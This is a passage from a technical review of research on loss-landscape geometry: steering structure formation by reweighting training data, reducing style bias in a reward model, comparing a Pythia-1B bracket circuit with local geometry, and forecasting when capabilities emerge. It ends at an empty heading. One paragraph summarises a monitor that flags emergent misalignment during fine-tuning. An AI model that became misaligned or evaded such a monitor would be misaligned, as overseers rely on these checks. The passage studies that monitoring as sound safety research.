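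The experiment had no control in which the researchers reweighted random tokens, or tokens picked by a simple rule such as "this pair has occurred before". Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, included random controls in a similar experiment on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They used classical influence functions to find the training samples that most raised a known score for induction heads. Many of these samples were repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX. Duplicating up to 10% of the training samples, selected by this method, made the heads form earlier, and removing them made the heads form later. Duplicating or removing random samples had almost no effect. In both cases the heads eventually reached similar scores, so the selected samples mainly affected the speed of formation.

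Researchers who already know what an induction head does can therefore control the timing of induction heads without using degeneracy. Wang and Murfet needed that knowledge to choose the second component as the target, but not to calculate their token scores. Calculating the scores took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tried to change the "spacing fin", a group of spacing tokens that stood out on maps of the model's susceptibilities. They edited the training text by hand, without using a response matrix, to replace each run of spaces with a single space. After retraining, the model's map no longer had a coherent fin. The retrained model did slightly worse than the original on the unedited text but about as well on the edited text, which suggests that the edit mostly affected how the model handles runs of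 spaces.

They then tried to create a fin by replacing half of the closing curly brackets in the training text with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The new model's map had a fin ordered by the number of preceding brackets. Creating a fin is a more demanding test than removing one, but the new model's map included tokens from the edited text, while the original model's map used only the original text. Mapping the edited text with the original model would show how much of the new fin came from training and how much from the tokens on the map.

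### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

The parentheses experiment targets the LLC directly. It uses a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses, and the Nested rule also requires that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The training data leave out strings on which the rules disagree, such as `))((`, so researchers can test a network on them to find out which rule it learned. Most networks followed one rule fairly consistently. Depth, weight decay and the random seed affected which one they learned, and one-layer networks never learned the Nested rule.

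Both rules fit the data equally well, so the one with the lower LLC has the higher posterior probability, as in grokking. If we ignore the smaller terms in the free energy, raising one solution's LLC by Δλ divides its odds against the other by *n*^Δλ. With the *n* = 200,000 training strings used here, an increase of 0.5 would divide the odds by about 450.

To find strings that would raise one LLC more than the other, Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings. They compared the three networks closest to the Nested rule with the three closest to Equal-Count. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudo-inverse weights each string by the difference between its two susceptibilities. Two kinds of string stood out:

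- "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They should raise the LLC of the Nested solution.
- "Almost equal" strings, such as `))()`, have two parentheses too many of one kind and tend to close parentheses before opening them. They should raise the LLC of the Equal-Count solution.

Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding them gives no evidence about which rule is right. The researchers generated thousands more of each kind, substituted them for other false strings, and trained 100 networks on each dataset. The table gives the average share of the left-out strings that the networks rejected. This share is 1 for a perfect Nested network and 0 for a perfect Equal-Count network.

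| Training data | Average share rejected |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, and extra "almost nested" strings eliminated the Nested solution. The LLC estimates for the "almost nested" dataset agreed with the theory, rising at Nested solutions and hardly changing at Equal-Count ones. For the "almost equal" dataset, the theory predicted that the LLC would rise at Equal-Count solutions, but it fell everywhere, and most at Nested solutions. The difference between the two LLCs still moved in favour of the Nested rule, though not in the way the researchers had intended. They suggest that the change to the data was too large for a calculation that assumes small changes.

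This procedure is not label-free, because the researchers needed trained examples of both solutions and used the left-out strings to tell them apart. They also chose which strings to generate partly by how easy the strings were to describe. They set aside some true strings whose differences were about as extreme as those of the "almost equal" strings, because they saw no clear pattern in them.

### What the interventions say about causes

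These experiments show that susceptibilities can identify data that affect which structures form. This is stronger evidence than a plateau that coincides with a new circuit, but it does not show that the geometry produces the structure, because reweighting the data changes both the geometry and what the network has to learn.

In the induction experiment, for example, a weight of 0 gives the network almost no reward for predicting repeated phrases, which is enough to keep induction heads from forming. A measurement that only identified which tokens depend on the circuit would have led to the same intervention.

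The parentheses experiment is more informative, because both rules remain perfect on the new data and the theory predicts which one should gain. But its result may have a simpler explanation too. "Almost nested" strings break the nesting rule only at the very end, so they may be harder for a network that is starting to check nesting than for one that counts. Two altered datasets are too few to separate this from an effect of the LLC. A better test would use many datasets, including some on which difficulty and the LLC predict opposite shifts. Another would change a solution's degeneracy while keeping the data fixed.

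The argument also assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis and regard their results as further support for it. However, training on the original data produced a mixture of Nested and Equal-Count networks. By the free-energy formula, an LLC difference of 1 would give odds of about 200,000 to 1, so a mixture is surprising unless the two LLCs were almost equal. The formula leaves out the random starting point, which clearly affects which rule a network learns.

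The timing is also mismatched, because Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in finished networks but then applied the new data from the start of training, before the circuit or the rule existed. They propose adjusting the data during training instead, but have not tested this.

### Reducing style bias in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get higher scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Many reward models come to prefer long answers and answers with headings and lists, even when those answers are wrong.

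The researchers measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The better answer is longer or more heavily formatted in Easy comparisons, matches the other in style in Normal ones, and is shorter or more plainly formatted in Hard ones. They trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs, and it scored 87.6% on Easy but 42.4% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing.

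The rows of the response matrix were the average losses on these groups of comparisons, not the LLCs of components. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can choose useful data at this scale, but says little about whether geometry reveals internal structure. One target used three losses and asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. A second target used 15, with separate losses for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs:

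| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-loss target reduced the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 45 points to 17. Some drop in Easy accuracy is expected, since a biased model gets some of those comparisons right by relying on style. Accuracy on Normal comparisons, where style doesn't help identify the better answer, barely changed, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points for chat but only 0.3 points for code.

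The worst side effect was a fall in Easy accuracy from 96% to 52% on harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the better answer helps and the worse one refuses. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. The method had given these pairs low weights, including negative weights for 27% of them, which the researchers implemented by swapping the better and worse answers. When they reset all these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, with no loss of the improvement on Hard.

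The closest published alternative is *SteerRM* (2026), which suppresses sparse-autoencoder features linked to formatting while the reward model runs. Its best gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main setup and 13.2 when it used RM-Bench samples to choose the features, while patterning gained 14.2. The gains come from different reward models, so they are not directly comparable. *SteerRM* requires no training. Patterning required about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs to compute the susceptibilities, then retraining for each target.

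As another baseline, the researchers reweighted pairs by length alone. This overshot, with 72.0% on Hard and 46.3% on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. They ran it only once and did not tune its strength, so weaker reweighting might have done better. They also did not test whether classical influence functions would have produced equally good weights.

The new weights also raised Hard accuracy for other models in the same family, by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion. Llama 3.1 8B, from a different family, gained only 2.8 points.

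No test was fully independent, because RM-Bench both defined the target and measured success, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The intervention was also far too large for the theory to guarantee its effect. The linear formula predicted that the loss on Hard comparisons would fall by about 2, but a model that guesses has a loss of only 0.69.

Length is also one of the easier biases to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that simple corrections work for biases towards length, confidence and answer position, but not for sycophancy, which means favouring answers that agree with the user. Wang and colleagues expect sycophancy to be harder to target because it is harder to separate from real quality. They did not train a language model with the corrected reward model, so the effect on its answers is unknown.

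## A known circuit in Pythia-1B compared with the geometry around it

Patterning changed the behaviour of a reward model with 9 billion parameters, but nobody had mapped the mechanisms inside that model, so the measurements could not be compared with a known structure. Most work on the larger Pythia models has the same gap. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) filled it for one skill in Pythia-1B in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They located a circuit by intervening on the network, without using its loss landscape, and then measured the landscape around every component at all 154 public checkpoints. They wanted to see whether the components that matter more are also more tightly constrained, and whether importance and constraint change at the same times.

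The circuit had to come from a separate source, because one found using the geometry would tend to match it. The stage studies had this weakness because they started from plateaus in the LLC.

### A circuit for closing brackets

The task is to close nested brackets. After `( [ ] (`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `)`. A simple algorithm solves this by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, each closing bracket removes the top one, and the next closing bracket must match whatever is on top. The algorithm gives the exact contents of the stack at every position, so researchers can check whether a network represents and uses them. The main test strings had four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep.

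Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues set the output of each component to zero (zero-ablation). They also started from an ablated network and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80% of its usual margin between the right closing bracket and a wrong one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to help assign roles to 26 components. These components encode the current token, update the stack, read off the required type of bracket, convert it into a closing bracket or adjust the final prediction.

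A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested the roles on new strings. They identified 24 directions in the network's internal activity that encode the stack, and removed them from the outputs of the components that update the stack. Accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

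The circuit explains only part of the skill. When the researchers kept only the variables they had named in the outputs of 24 components, the network retained 76% of its margin. The finished model predicts the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time, although most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. It acquires the skill gradually, so there is no sharp transition whose timing the experiment could measure.

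Individual components also changed roles. One head in layer 7 helped on strings with two types of bracket at step 1,000, but by step 32,000 the network did better on them without it. The researchers therefore repeated the ablations at every checkpoint instead of assuming that the final circuit had existed all along.

### Ordinary chains leave the neighbourhood

Ji and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered network. This divergence is zero when the predictions match and positive otherwise, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, as with the "behavioural loss" of Bushnaq and colleagues. This removes the objection that mid-training checkpoints have no LLC.

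They also set limits on each draw. The divergence had to stay below 0.02, the ordinary loss could change by at most 0.1, and accuracy could change by at most 2 percentage points. No weight matrix could move by more than half its typical weight. Draws came from a Gaussian centered on the checkpoint, with a standard deviation for each matrix equal to a fraction *r* of its typical weight. At *r* = 0.025, all 256 draws stayed within the limits for 99.96% of the component-checkpoint pairs in a panel of 33 components. At *r* = 0.2, this was true for only 52%.

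To see whether SGLD would stay within the same limits, the researchers ran chains on five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. They used their own weakly localized settings, the settings of the reference software for LLC estimation, and a version with very strong localization. The table gives medians, except in the last column:

| Settings | Localization *γ* | Displacement, in typical weights | Divergence | Chains within the limits |
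|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak localization | 0.012–0.1 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 0 of 48 |
| Reference settings, small steps | 100 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0 of 48 |
| Reference settings, larger steps | 100 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 0 of 48 |
| Strong localization | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 48 of 48 |

The noise explains the distance. Over 160 steps with a step size of 0.000025, noise alone gives each weight a standard deviation of √(160 × 0.000025), or about 0.063, while a typical weight is only about 0.024. In the weakly localized chains, the loss gradient moved the weights about a hundred-thousandth as far as the noise did at each step. For the finished model as a whole, the loss on closing brackets averaged 10.6 along the chain, compared with 1.4 at the checkpoint and 10.8 for uniform guessing.

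The reference settings use a much stronger gradient, but it made the chains train the model on the small batch of test strings, so the loss often fell below its starting value. The resulting estimates were negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases at each setting.

A stronger pull towards the checkpoint would reduce the displacement, but the researchers calculate that keeping it to 5% of a typical weight requires *γ* to be about 700,000. The gradient is then negligible compared with the pull, and the chain samples only the prior, the Gaussian that the localization term defines. The average loss along the chain still depends on curvature, but the loss no longer influences where the chain goes.

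Raising the inverse temperature would strengthen the gradient again. Ji and colleagues tried this on seven components with a sampler that can reject bad steps. At inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, most chains failed the convergence checks. They therefore used sampling only where the draws stayed close to the prior, and calculated the rest from the curvature.

### Adding up curvature or counting directions

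This calculation assumes that the loss is quadratic near the checkpoint. We can then choose coordinates in which it is a sum of terms ½*μ*ᵢ*u*ᵢ², where *μ*ᵢ is the curvature in one direction. With this loss, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix. Let *τ* be the inverse temperature, written *nβ* earlier, and let *r* be the standard deviation of the prior, so that *γ* = 1/*r*². In a direction with curvature *μ*, the density of the draws is proportional to

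exp(−½(*τμ* + 1/*r*²)*u*²)

This is a Gaussian with variance *r*²/(1 + *τr*²*μ*). The average loss in that direction is ½*μ* times the variance. Multiplying by *τ* gives the contribution of one direction, which an earlier section stated without deriving it. The estimate is the sum over all directions:

estimated λ = ½ Σ *τr*²*μ*ᵢ / (1 + *τr*²*μ*ᵢ)

Ji and colleagues call the sum a "soft rank", because each direction counts for something between 0 and 1. Suppose a component has three directions, with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01. This is what each adds to the estimate:

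| *τr*² | *μ* = 10 | *μ* = 1 | *μ* = 0.01 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 1.495 |

When *τr*² is small, the estimate is close to ½*τr*² times the total curvature, so the steepest direction dominates. When *τr*² is large, every direction adds about one half, and the estimate approaches the exact λ of 3/2. In between, the estimate counts only the two steeper directions. If the largest curvature doubles to 20, the estimate in the first row nearly doubles, but the one in the last row hardly changes.

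In this example, the count is stable once *τr*² is large enough, but Pythia-1B's components have no such plateau. The researchers estimated the Fisher eigenvalues of all 144 components at every checkpoint and found no gap between large and small ones that would give a natural point to stop counting. Between *τr*² values of 10,000 and a million, the estimated count grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in *τr*², or roughly as its 0.6th power, and it grew faster beyond that.

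This may help explain why the estimates of Urdshals and colleagues changed with *β*. It may also explain why Cullen and colleagues found a log-linear relationship between *γ* and the estimated LLC of a single trained network. They considered this consistent with theory, since a more loosely localized sampler covers a larger volume. The soft-rank formula also predicts changes of this kind, because *β* and *γ* determine which curvatures are large enough to count.

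The lack of a gap also supports an objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that Watanabe's formula requires the singularity to remain exact with unlimited data. Ji and colleagues resolved eigenvalues as small as about a billionth. Directions with eigenvalues this small count fully towards the exact λ but hardly at all towards a practical estimate.

### How much the LLC adds to the Fisher information

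The Fisher information is an older and more common measure than the LLC, so it matters whether the LLC adds any information. In the exact theory, it often adds none. The rank of a component's Fisher matrix is the number of independent ways in which its weights can change the predictions. Ji and colleagues proved that if this rank stays constant near the checkpoint, λ is half the rank.

The condition can fail even for a simple model. The loss (*y* + *x*²)² has λ = 1/2, but if we hold *y* at zero, the loss becomes *x*⁴ and λ is 1/4. The Fisher matrix for *x* alone is zero at that point, so half its rank is 0 rather than 1/4. Refined LLCs also hold all the other weights fixed, so they could in principle detect something that the Fisher rank misses.

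In Pythia-1B, the average loss of the draws at *r* = 0.025 differed from the quadratic approximation by a median of 0.04%. At *τr*² = 10,000, the non-quadratic terms changed the estimate by about 0.03%. So wherever the network's predictions stayed nearly the same, the Fisher eigenvalues gave almost the whole estimate. Directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, the kind of degeneracy that distinguishes the LLC from curvature, contributed very little to the practical estimate. This does not show that the exact λ is half the Fisher rank, because λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, which these measurements do not reach.

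### Do geometry and causal effect change together?

To measure a component's causal effect, the researchers zero-ablated it and computed how far the predictions moved from the intact network's. They compared this effect with three measures. The Fisher trace is the total curvature over the component's weights. The count is the soft-rank estimate at *τr*² = 1,000,000. The gain Fisher is the curvature in the single direction that scales the component's whole output up or down.

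For each component, they took the changes between neighbouring checkpoints and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the largest changes in one quantity coincide with the largest in the other. They adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the component's weights and the training step. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the median ablation effect of all components instead of its own:

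| Measure | All 144 | Circuit (26) | Others (118) | All 144, paired with the median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The last column shows that the Fisher trace follows the model-wide trend as closely as it follows the component's own effect, so most of the 0.51 may reflect changes that happen throughout the network. Some of it is specific to the component, because pairing the trace with the effect of another component chosen at random gave only 0.26. But the trace is more useful for finding when the model as a whole is changing than for locating the change.

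The count is much more specific to each component, as a search for structure requires, but it barely tracks the growth of the circuit's components (0.09). Ji and colleagues suggest that these components became more important by acting more strongly along directions the data already constrained. That would barely change the count, just as doubling the largest curvature barely changed it in the three-direction example. The count is the closest of the three measures to the LLC, and it worked worst on the components of the circuit the study set out to detect.

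The gain Fisher follows ablation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because both scale a component's output. Zero-ablation scales the output all the way to zero, while the gain Fisher measures how the predictions respond to a small change along the same path. It is therefore a gentle form of ablation, and it doesn't require singular learning theory. It is still useful as a label-free measure because it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the missing output. After the researchers adjusted for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07).

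All three measures also depend on the choice of data. The researchers measured them on bracket strings, only at positions where a closing bracket came next, and someone who did not already suspect a bracket circuit would not have chosen this data.

### Changes that come from other components

A component's geometry can change while its own weights stay the same, because the geometry also depends on the input the component receives from earlier layers and on how later layers use its output. Ji and colleagues separated these influences by building hybrid networks with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. For the 33 components in the panel, later layers accounted for 44% of the change in the Fisher trace, earlier layers for 35%, and the components' own weights for 21%.

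The trace rose late in training for nearly all components. Changes in the earlier layers accounted for more than all of the typical rise, while changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered the trace. This makes it harder to locate new structure with refined LLCs. Holding the other weights fixed during sampling isolates a component at one checkpoint, but those weights still change between checkpoints, so a rise in one head's curve may come from changes elsewhere in the network.

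### Redundant heads and interacting pairs

Measuring components one at a time can be misleading, as the eight heads in the first layer show. At step 32,000, ablating any one of them had little effect, and the eight changes in the margin added up to 0.08. Ablating all eight together reduced the margin by 2.80, evidently because the other heads could compensate when only one was removed.

Adding up the heads' separate Fisher traces did not reveal this. Between checkpoints, changes in the sum had a correlation of 0.71 with the total of the individual ablation effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of ablating all the heads together. Monitoring each head's curve would therefore have revealed little about how much the model relied on the group.

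Measuring the group jointly should help in principle. Ji and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs *a* + *b* − *ab*, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. If *u* and *v* are the changes in the two weights, the squared error is *u*²*v*². When either weight is fixed at its trained value, the error is zero for every value of the other, so both separate LLCs are zero, but the joint LLC is 1/2.

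They measured the eight heads jointly at only three checkpoints. The joint estimate for the finished model was 3.90, 5.8% less than the sum of the separate estimates. The soft-rank formula predicts such a shortfall when weights in different heads can partly offset one another. But the joint estimate did not follow the effect of joint ablation either. Between step 32,000 and the end of training, it rose from 1.80 to 3.90, while the damage to the margin from joint ablation fell from 2.80 to 1.56. The two damage figures use different measures and test strings, so this comparison is rough.

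The researchers also measured the interaction curvature of pairs of components, which is how much scaling one component's output changes the network's response to scaling the other. This should indicate which pairs do more or less damage when ablated together than their separate effects suggest. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation across training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings, compared with about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The difference appeared on every batch, but a correlation of 0.16 is too weak to identify which pairs interact.

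### From bracket strings to ordinary text

At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimate and zero-ablation gave fairly similar rankings of the 144 components, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers used *r* = 0.1 and *τ* = 1,000, so *τr*² was 10 and the estimate mostly added up curvature. Its ranking was almost identical to that of the Fisher trace, with a correlation of 0.997. The agreement with ablation therefore reflects curvature more than degeneracy.

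The correlation with ablation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and it was slightly negative among the attention heads. The natural sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, so this correlation is less certain. The researchers had also not identified the circuit on natural text. However, they found that removing the stack directions reduced accuracy on natural text too, so at least part of the mechanism also operates there.

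The choice of units also made a large difference, although it cannot affect the exact λ. The main measurements scale each displacement to the typical weight in its matrix. With the same absolute displacement for every weight, the correlation rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. Part of this increase may come from the overall size of the displacements, which also changed.

Ji and colleagues list one model, one synthetic task, one main batch of inputs and a fixed choice of units as limitations. They repeated the measurements for the panel of 33 components on a second batch and got nearly identical curves, so the choice of inputs is the least important of these limitations. All the checkpoints come from a single training run, so another run might not show the same relationships.

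### What earlier LLC curves measured

These results raise the question of whether earlier curves of the estimated LLC reflect degeneracy, as intended, or curvature, or disturbances so large that the estimate provides little information about the landscape close to the checkpoint.

For language models, large disturbances are probably a major part of the answer. Ji and colleagues limit the change in loss to 0.1, whereas the earlier estimates for the two-layer transformer and some for the Pythia models imply rises of roughly 5.

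An estimate made this way can end up simply mirroring the checkpoint's loss, rising when the loss falls. It is proportional to the average loss along the chain minus the loss at the checkpoint, so if every chain damages the network enough to reach a similar loss, only the checkpoint's loss varies. This nearly happened in Pythia-1B with weak localization, where the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. The pattern was much weaker after step 2,000, when the loss changed less.

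This can't explain all the earlier curves. In two stages of the regression transformer's training, the estimated LLC fell along with the loss, whereas an upside-down loss curve would have risen. The curves also don't simply repeat the total curvature, since the Hessian trace showed only one of the four stage boundaries in that model. A count of curved directions might have shown more of the boundaries, and the regression transformer is small enough for someone to check this by computing its Fisher eigenvalues.

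A measurement based on large disturbances can still be informative. In Pythia-1B, the SGLD estimates for individual components rose as a probe became better at reading one internal variable, the distance back to the most recent unmatched bracket. The median correlation was 0.46 after adjustments, and none of the local measures tracked the variable's development as well. But the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates followed a slow trend and could not date a particular change. Any case for using this signal must be empirical, because the theorems about λ and free energy do not apply to disturbances of this size.

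The closest thing to an answer from the method's developers predates this study. Hitchcock and Hoogland wrote that what determines the region a chain effectively explores is a central open issue. They could defend themselves by citing their tests on deep linear networks. They had also recommended the adaptive RMSProp version, whereas Ji and colleagues' study of displacement tested only plain SGLD.

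Switching to the adaptive sampler does not fix weak localization, though it might keep the chain closer to the checkpoint in steep directions. Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler with *γ* = 300, which on its own allows each weight a standard deviation of about 0.058, more than twice the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. The loss rose along their chains, which shows that the weights did not move only in flat directions, where movement that large would be harmless.

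## Whether a signal precedes a capability in public model checkpoints

Copying is a better test of timing than the bracket skill that Ji and colleagues studied, because Pythia models learn to continue a repeated random sequence within a short period early in training. Researchers also know which attention heads do the copying.

### Detecting, noticing and forecasting

Detecting a change afterwards is the easiest task, because researchers can use the whole training run. Hoogland and colleagues did this by drawing stage boundaries on a smoothed LLC curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) introduces POLCA, a method that does it without the LLC. Lead time doesn't matter here, but a boundary drawn where nothing changed is still a false alarm.

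Detecting a change as it happens requires an alarm that uses only the checkpoints so far. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes such an alarm for fine-tuning runs that may make a model broadly misaligned. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the bad behaviour appeared, the alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, so the median lead was zero. The false-positive rate was 2%.

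A forecast has to come early enough to be useful and should predict when the capability will appear. The lead time is the step at which the capability appears minus the step at which the alarm goes off. A long lead time alone doesn't show that a signal is useful, because an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest lead time possible. Researchers therefore also need runs in which the capability never appears, so they can count false alarms.

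### Previous-token heads before copying

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) applied these standards to copying. The precursor was the strongest previous-token score among the attention heads in the early layers, and it counted as present at a score of 0.10. The capability counted as present when copying lowered the loss on repeated random sequences by at least 2 nats.

In all three families of public models, at least one checkpoint had the precursor but not yet the capability:

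| Models | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Next checkpoint, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

The copying advantage had reached 9.7 by the next Pythia checkpoint. In all five Pythia runs, on models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the alarm came one to eight checkpoints before copying. In four of the runs, it also came before the best alarm based on training loss.

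These runs show the order of events, but they can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all of the models learned to copy. The gaps between checkpoints also make the lead times imprecise. OLMo-2 could have started copying at any point between 1 and 21 billion tokens.

Howe therefore trained small transformers on artificial languages and measured them frequently. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and runs with an earlier alarm nearly always learned to copy earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on the loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change rather than forecasting it.

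To measure the false-alarm rate, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer. None triggered a false alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new runs, predicting a 300-step window for each. The prediction was correct for 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and for 9 of 10 with a different language.

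The rule failed in a language designed to defeat it, where the next token depended partly on the previous one. Previous-token heads were useful there even without repetition, so the rule gave false alarms in all ten networks that could not learn to copy. Howe fixed this by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time. The combined rule gave no false alarms in these ten networks and a median lead of 1,900 steps in ten others that did learn to copy. But using it requires a test for the capability as well as knowledge of the mechanism.

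The appropriate rule gave no false alarms on the 33 networks that could not learn to copy. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

Changing the learning rate or batch size changed the lead, but the alarm still came at about 84% of the time to copying. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore predict copying at about step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Predictions made this way were correct for all five new runs. The longer leads in Pythia don't seem to fit this pattern. An alarm two checkpoints before copying would have come by step 256, and copying was still absent at step 512, so copying came at least twice as late as the alarm. The predicted range extends only to 1.36 times the alarm step.

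The method works because Olsson and colleagues had already described the induction circuit. Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor.

### What the training settings predict

A forecast should also improve on what anyone could predict before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings largely determine when induction heads begin to form. With *B* sequences per batch and *C* tokens per sequence, the number of training steps is about

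e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. For Pythia's settings (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch), the formula predicts about step 390. In Howe's measurements, the rise occurs between steps 512 and 1,000, so the prediction is somewhat early, but the formula requires no internal measurement.

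A signal that changes shortly before step 1,000 in every Pythia model may therefore provide little information beyond the training settings. It is more informative if it also predicts which of several runs with the same settings will learn the capability first, as Howe's precursor did.

### A jump in how Pythia-1.4B's layers behave

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, used a signal that doesn't require a named mechanism. They described a document's representation at each layer with two numbers. The first measures how far the document's average token representation is from those of other documents, relative to the variation within the document. The second measures how many directions that variation occupies. As a document passes through the layers, the two numbers trace a path on a plane.

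In the later layers of eight trained models, the paths stayed in a small central region, while in untrained networks they mostly drifted away from it. Between steps 256 and 512 of Pythia-1.4B's training, the share of later-layer points inside the region rose from almost zero to a large majority. Over the same steps, "inertia", which is how much a path's movement at one layer carries over to the next, fell to nearly zero.

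If Pythia-1.4B learns to copy at the same time as the smaller models, this jump comes one checkpoint before copying. But Song and colleagues followed only one training run, and they did not measure copying or forecast any capability. Many other things also change around then. The jump may show that the network has begun to process text as trained models do, but not which abilities will follow.

The measurement also requires trained models to define the central region. Position alone can mislead, because the later-layer points were already inside the region at step 0, before any training, and only their inertia showed that they were passing through.

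### Early warnings from fluctuations and curvature

Hennick and Corlouer (2026) proposed a warning signal based on a "heat capacity", which they calculate from the eigenvalues of a matrix modelled on the density matrices of quantum physics. In physics, heat capacity measures fluctuations in energy, which often grow near a phase transition. Hennick and Corlouer reported precursors in four settings. But as Howe points out, they gave no lead time or false-alarm rate and did not compare the signal with simpler ones, so it has not yet been tested as a forecast.

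A further, theoretical reason for caution is that a warning based on fluctuations could miss first-order transitions like the one in Lavie and colleagues' copy-head model, which came without any observable sign.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tested a label-free signal that is closer to the LLC because it comes directly from the loss landscape. Starting from one checkpoint, Xu takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to the checkpoint and takes the steps in the opposite order. The "commutator defect" is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the sizes of the two steps that start at the checkpoint. If the gradients don't change from place to place, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero.

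The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the alarm preceded generalisation by 600 to 1,600 steps in all 12 modular arithmetic runs that grokked. Xu later found that it also preceded generalisation in 11 of 12 networks that learned to translate simple commands into actions, but never went off in the twelfth.

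The problem with using the defect to forecast grokking is that it gives false alarms. In modular arithmetic, the defect also rose to 30 to 50 times its early value on two tasks where the networks never generalised. It eventually rose much further in the runs that grokked, but the two groups overlapped early on, when a forecast would have been useful.

Howe had a similar failure with a label-free measure based on eigenvalues. It initially appeared to signal grokking 34,200 steps ahead. In a confirmation test with rules fixed in advance, it gave false alarms, and it turned out to be responding mainly to the changes Howe had made to training.

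### Concept Energy

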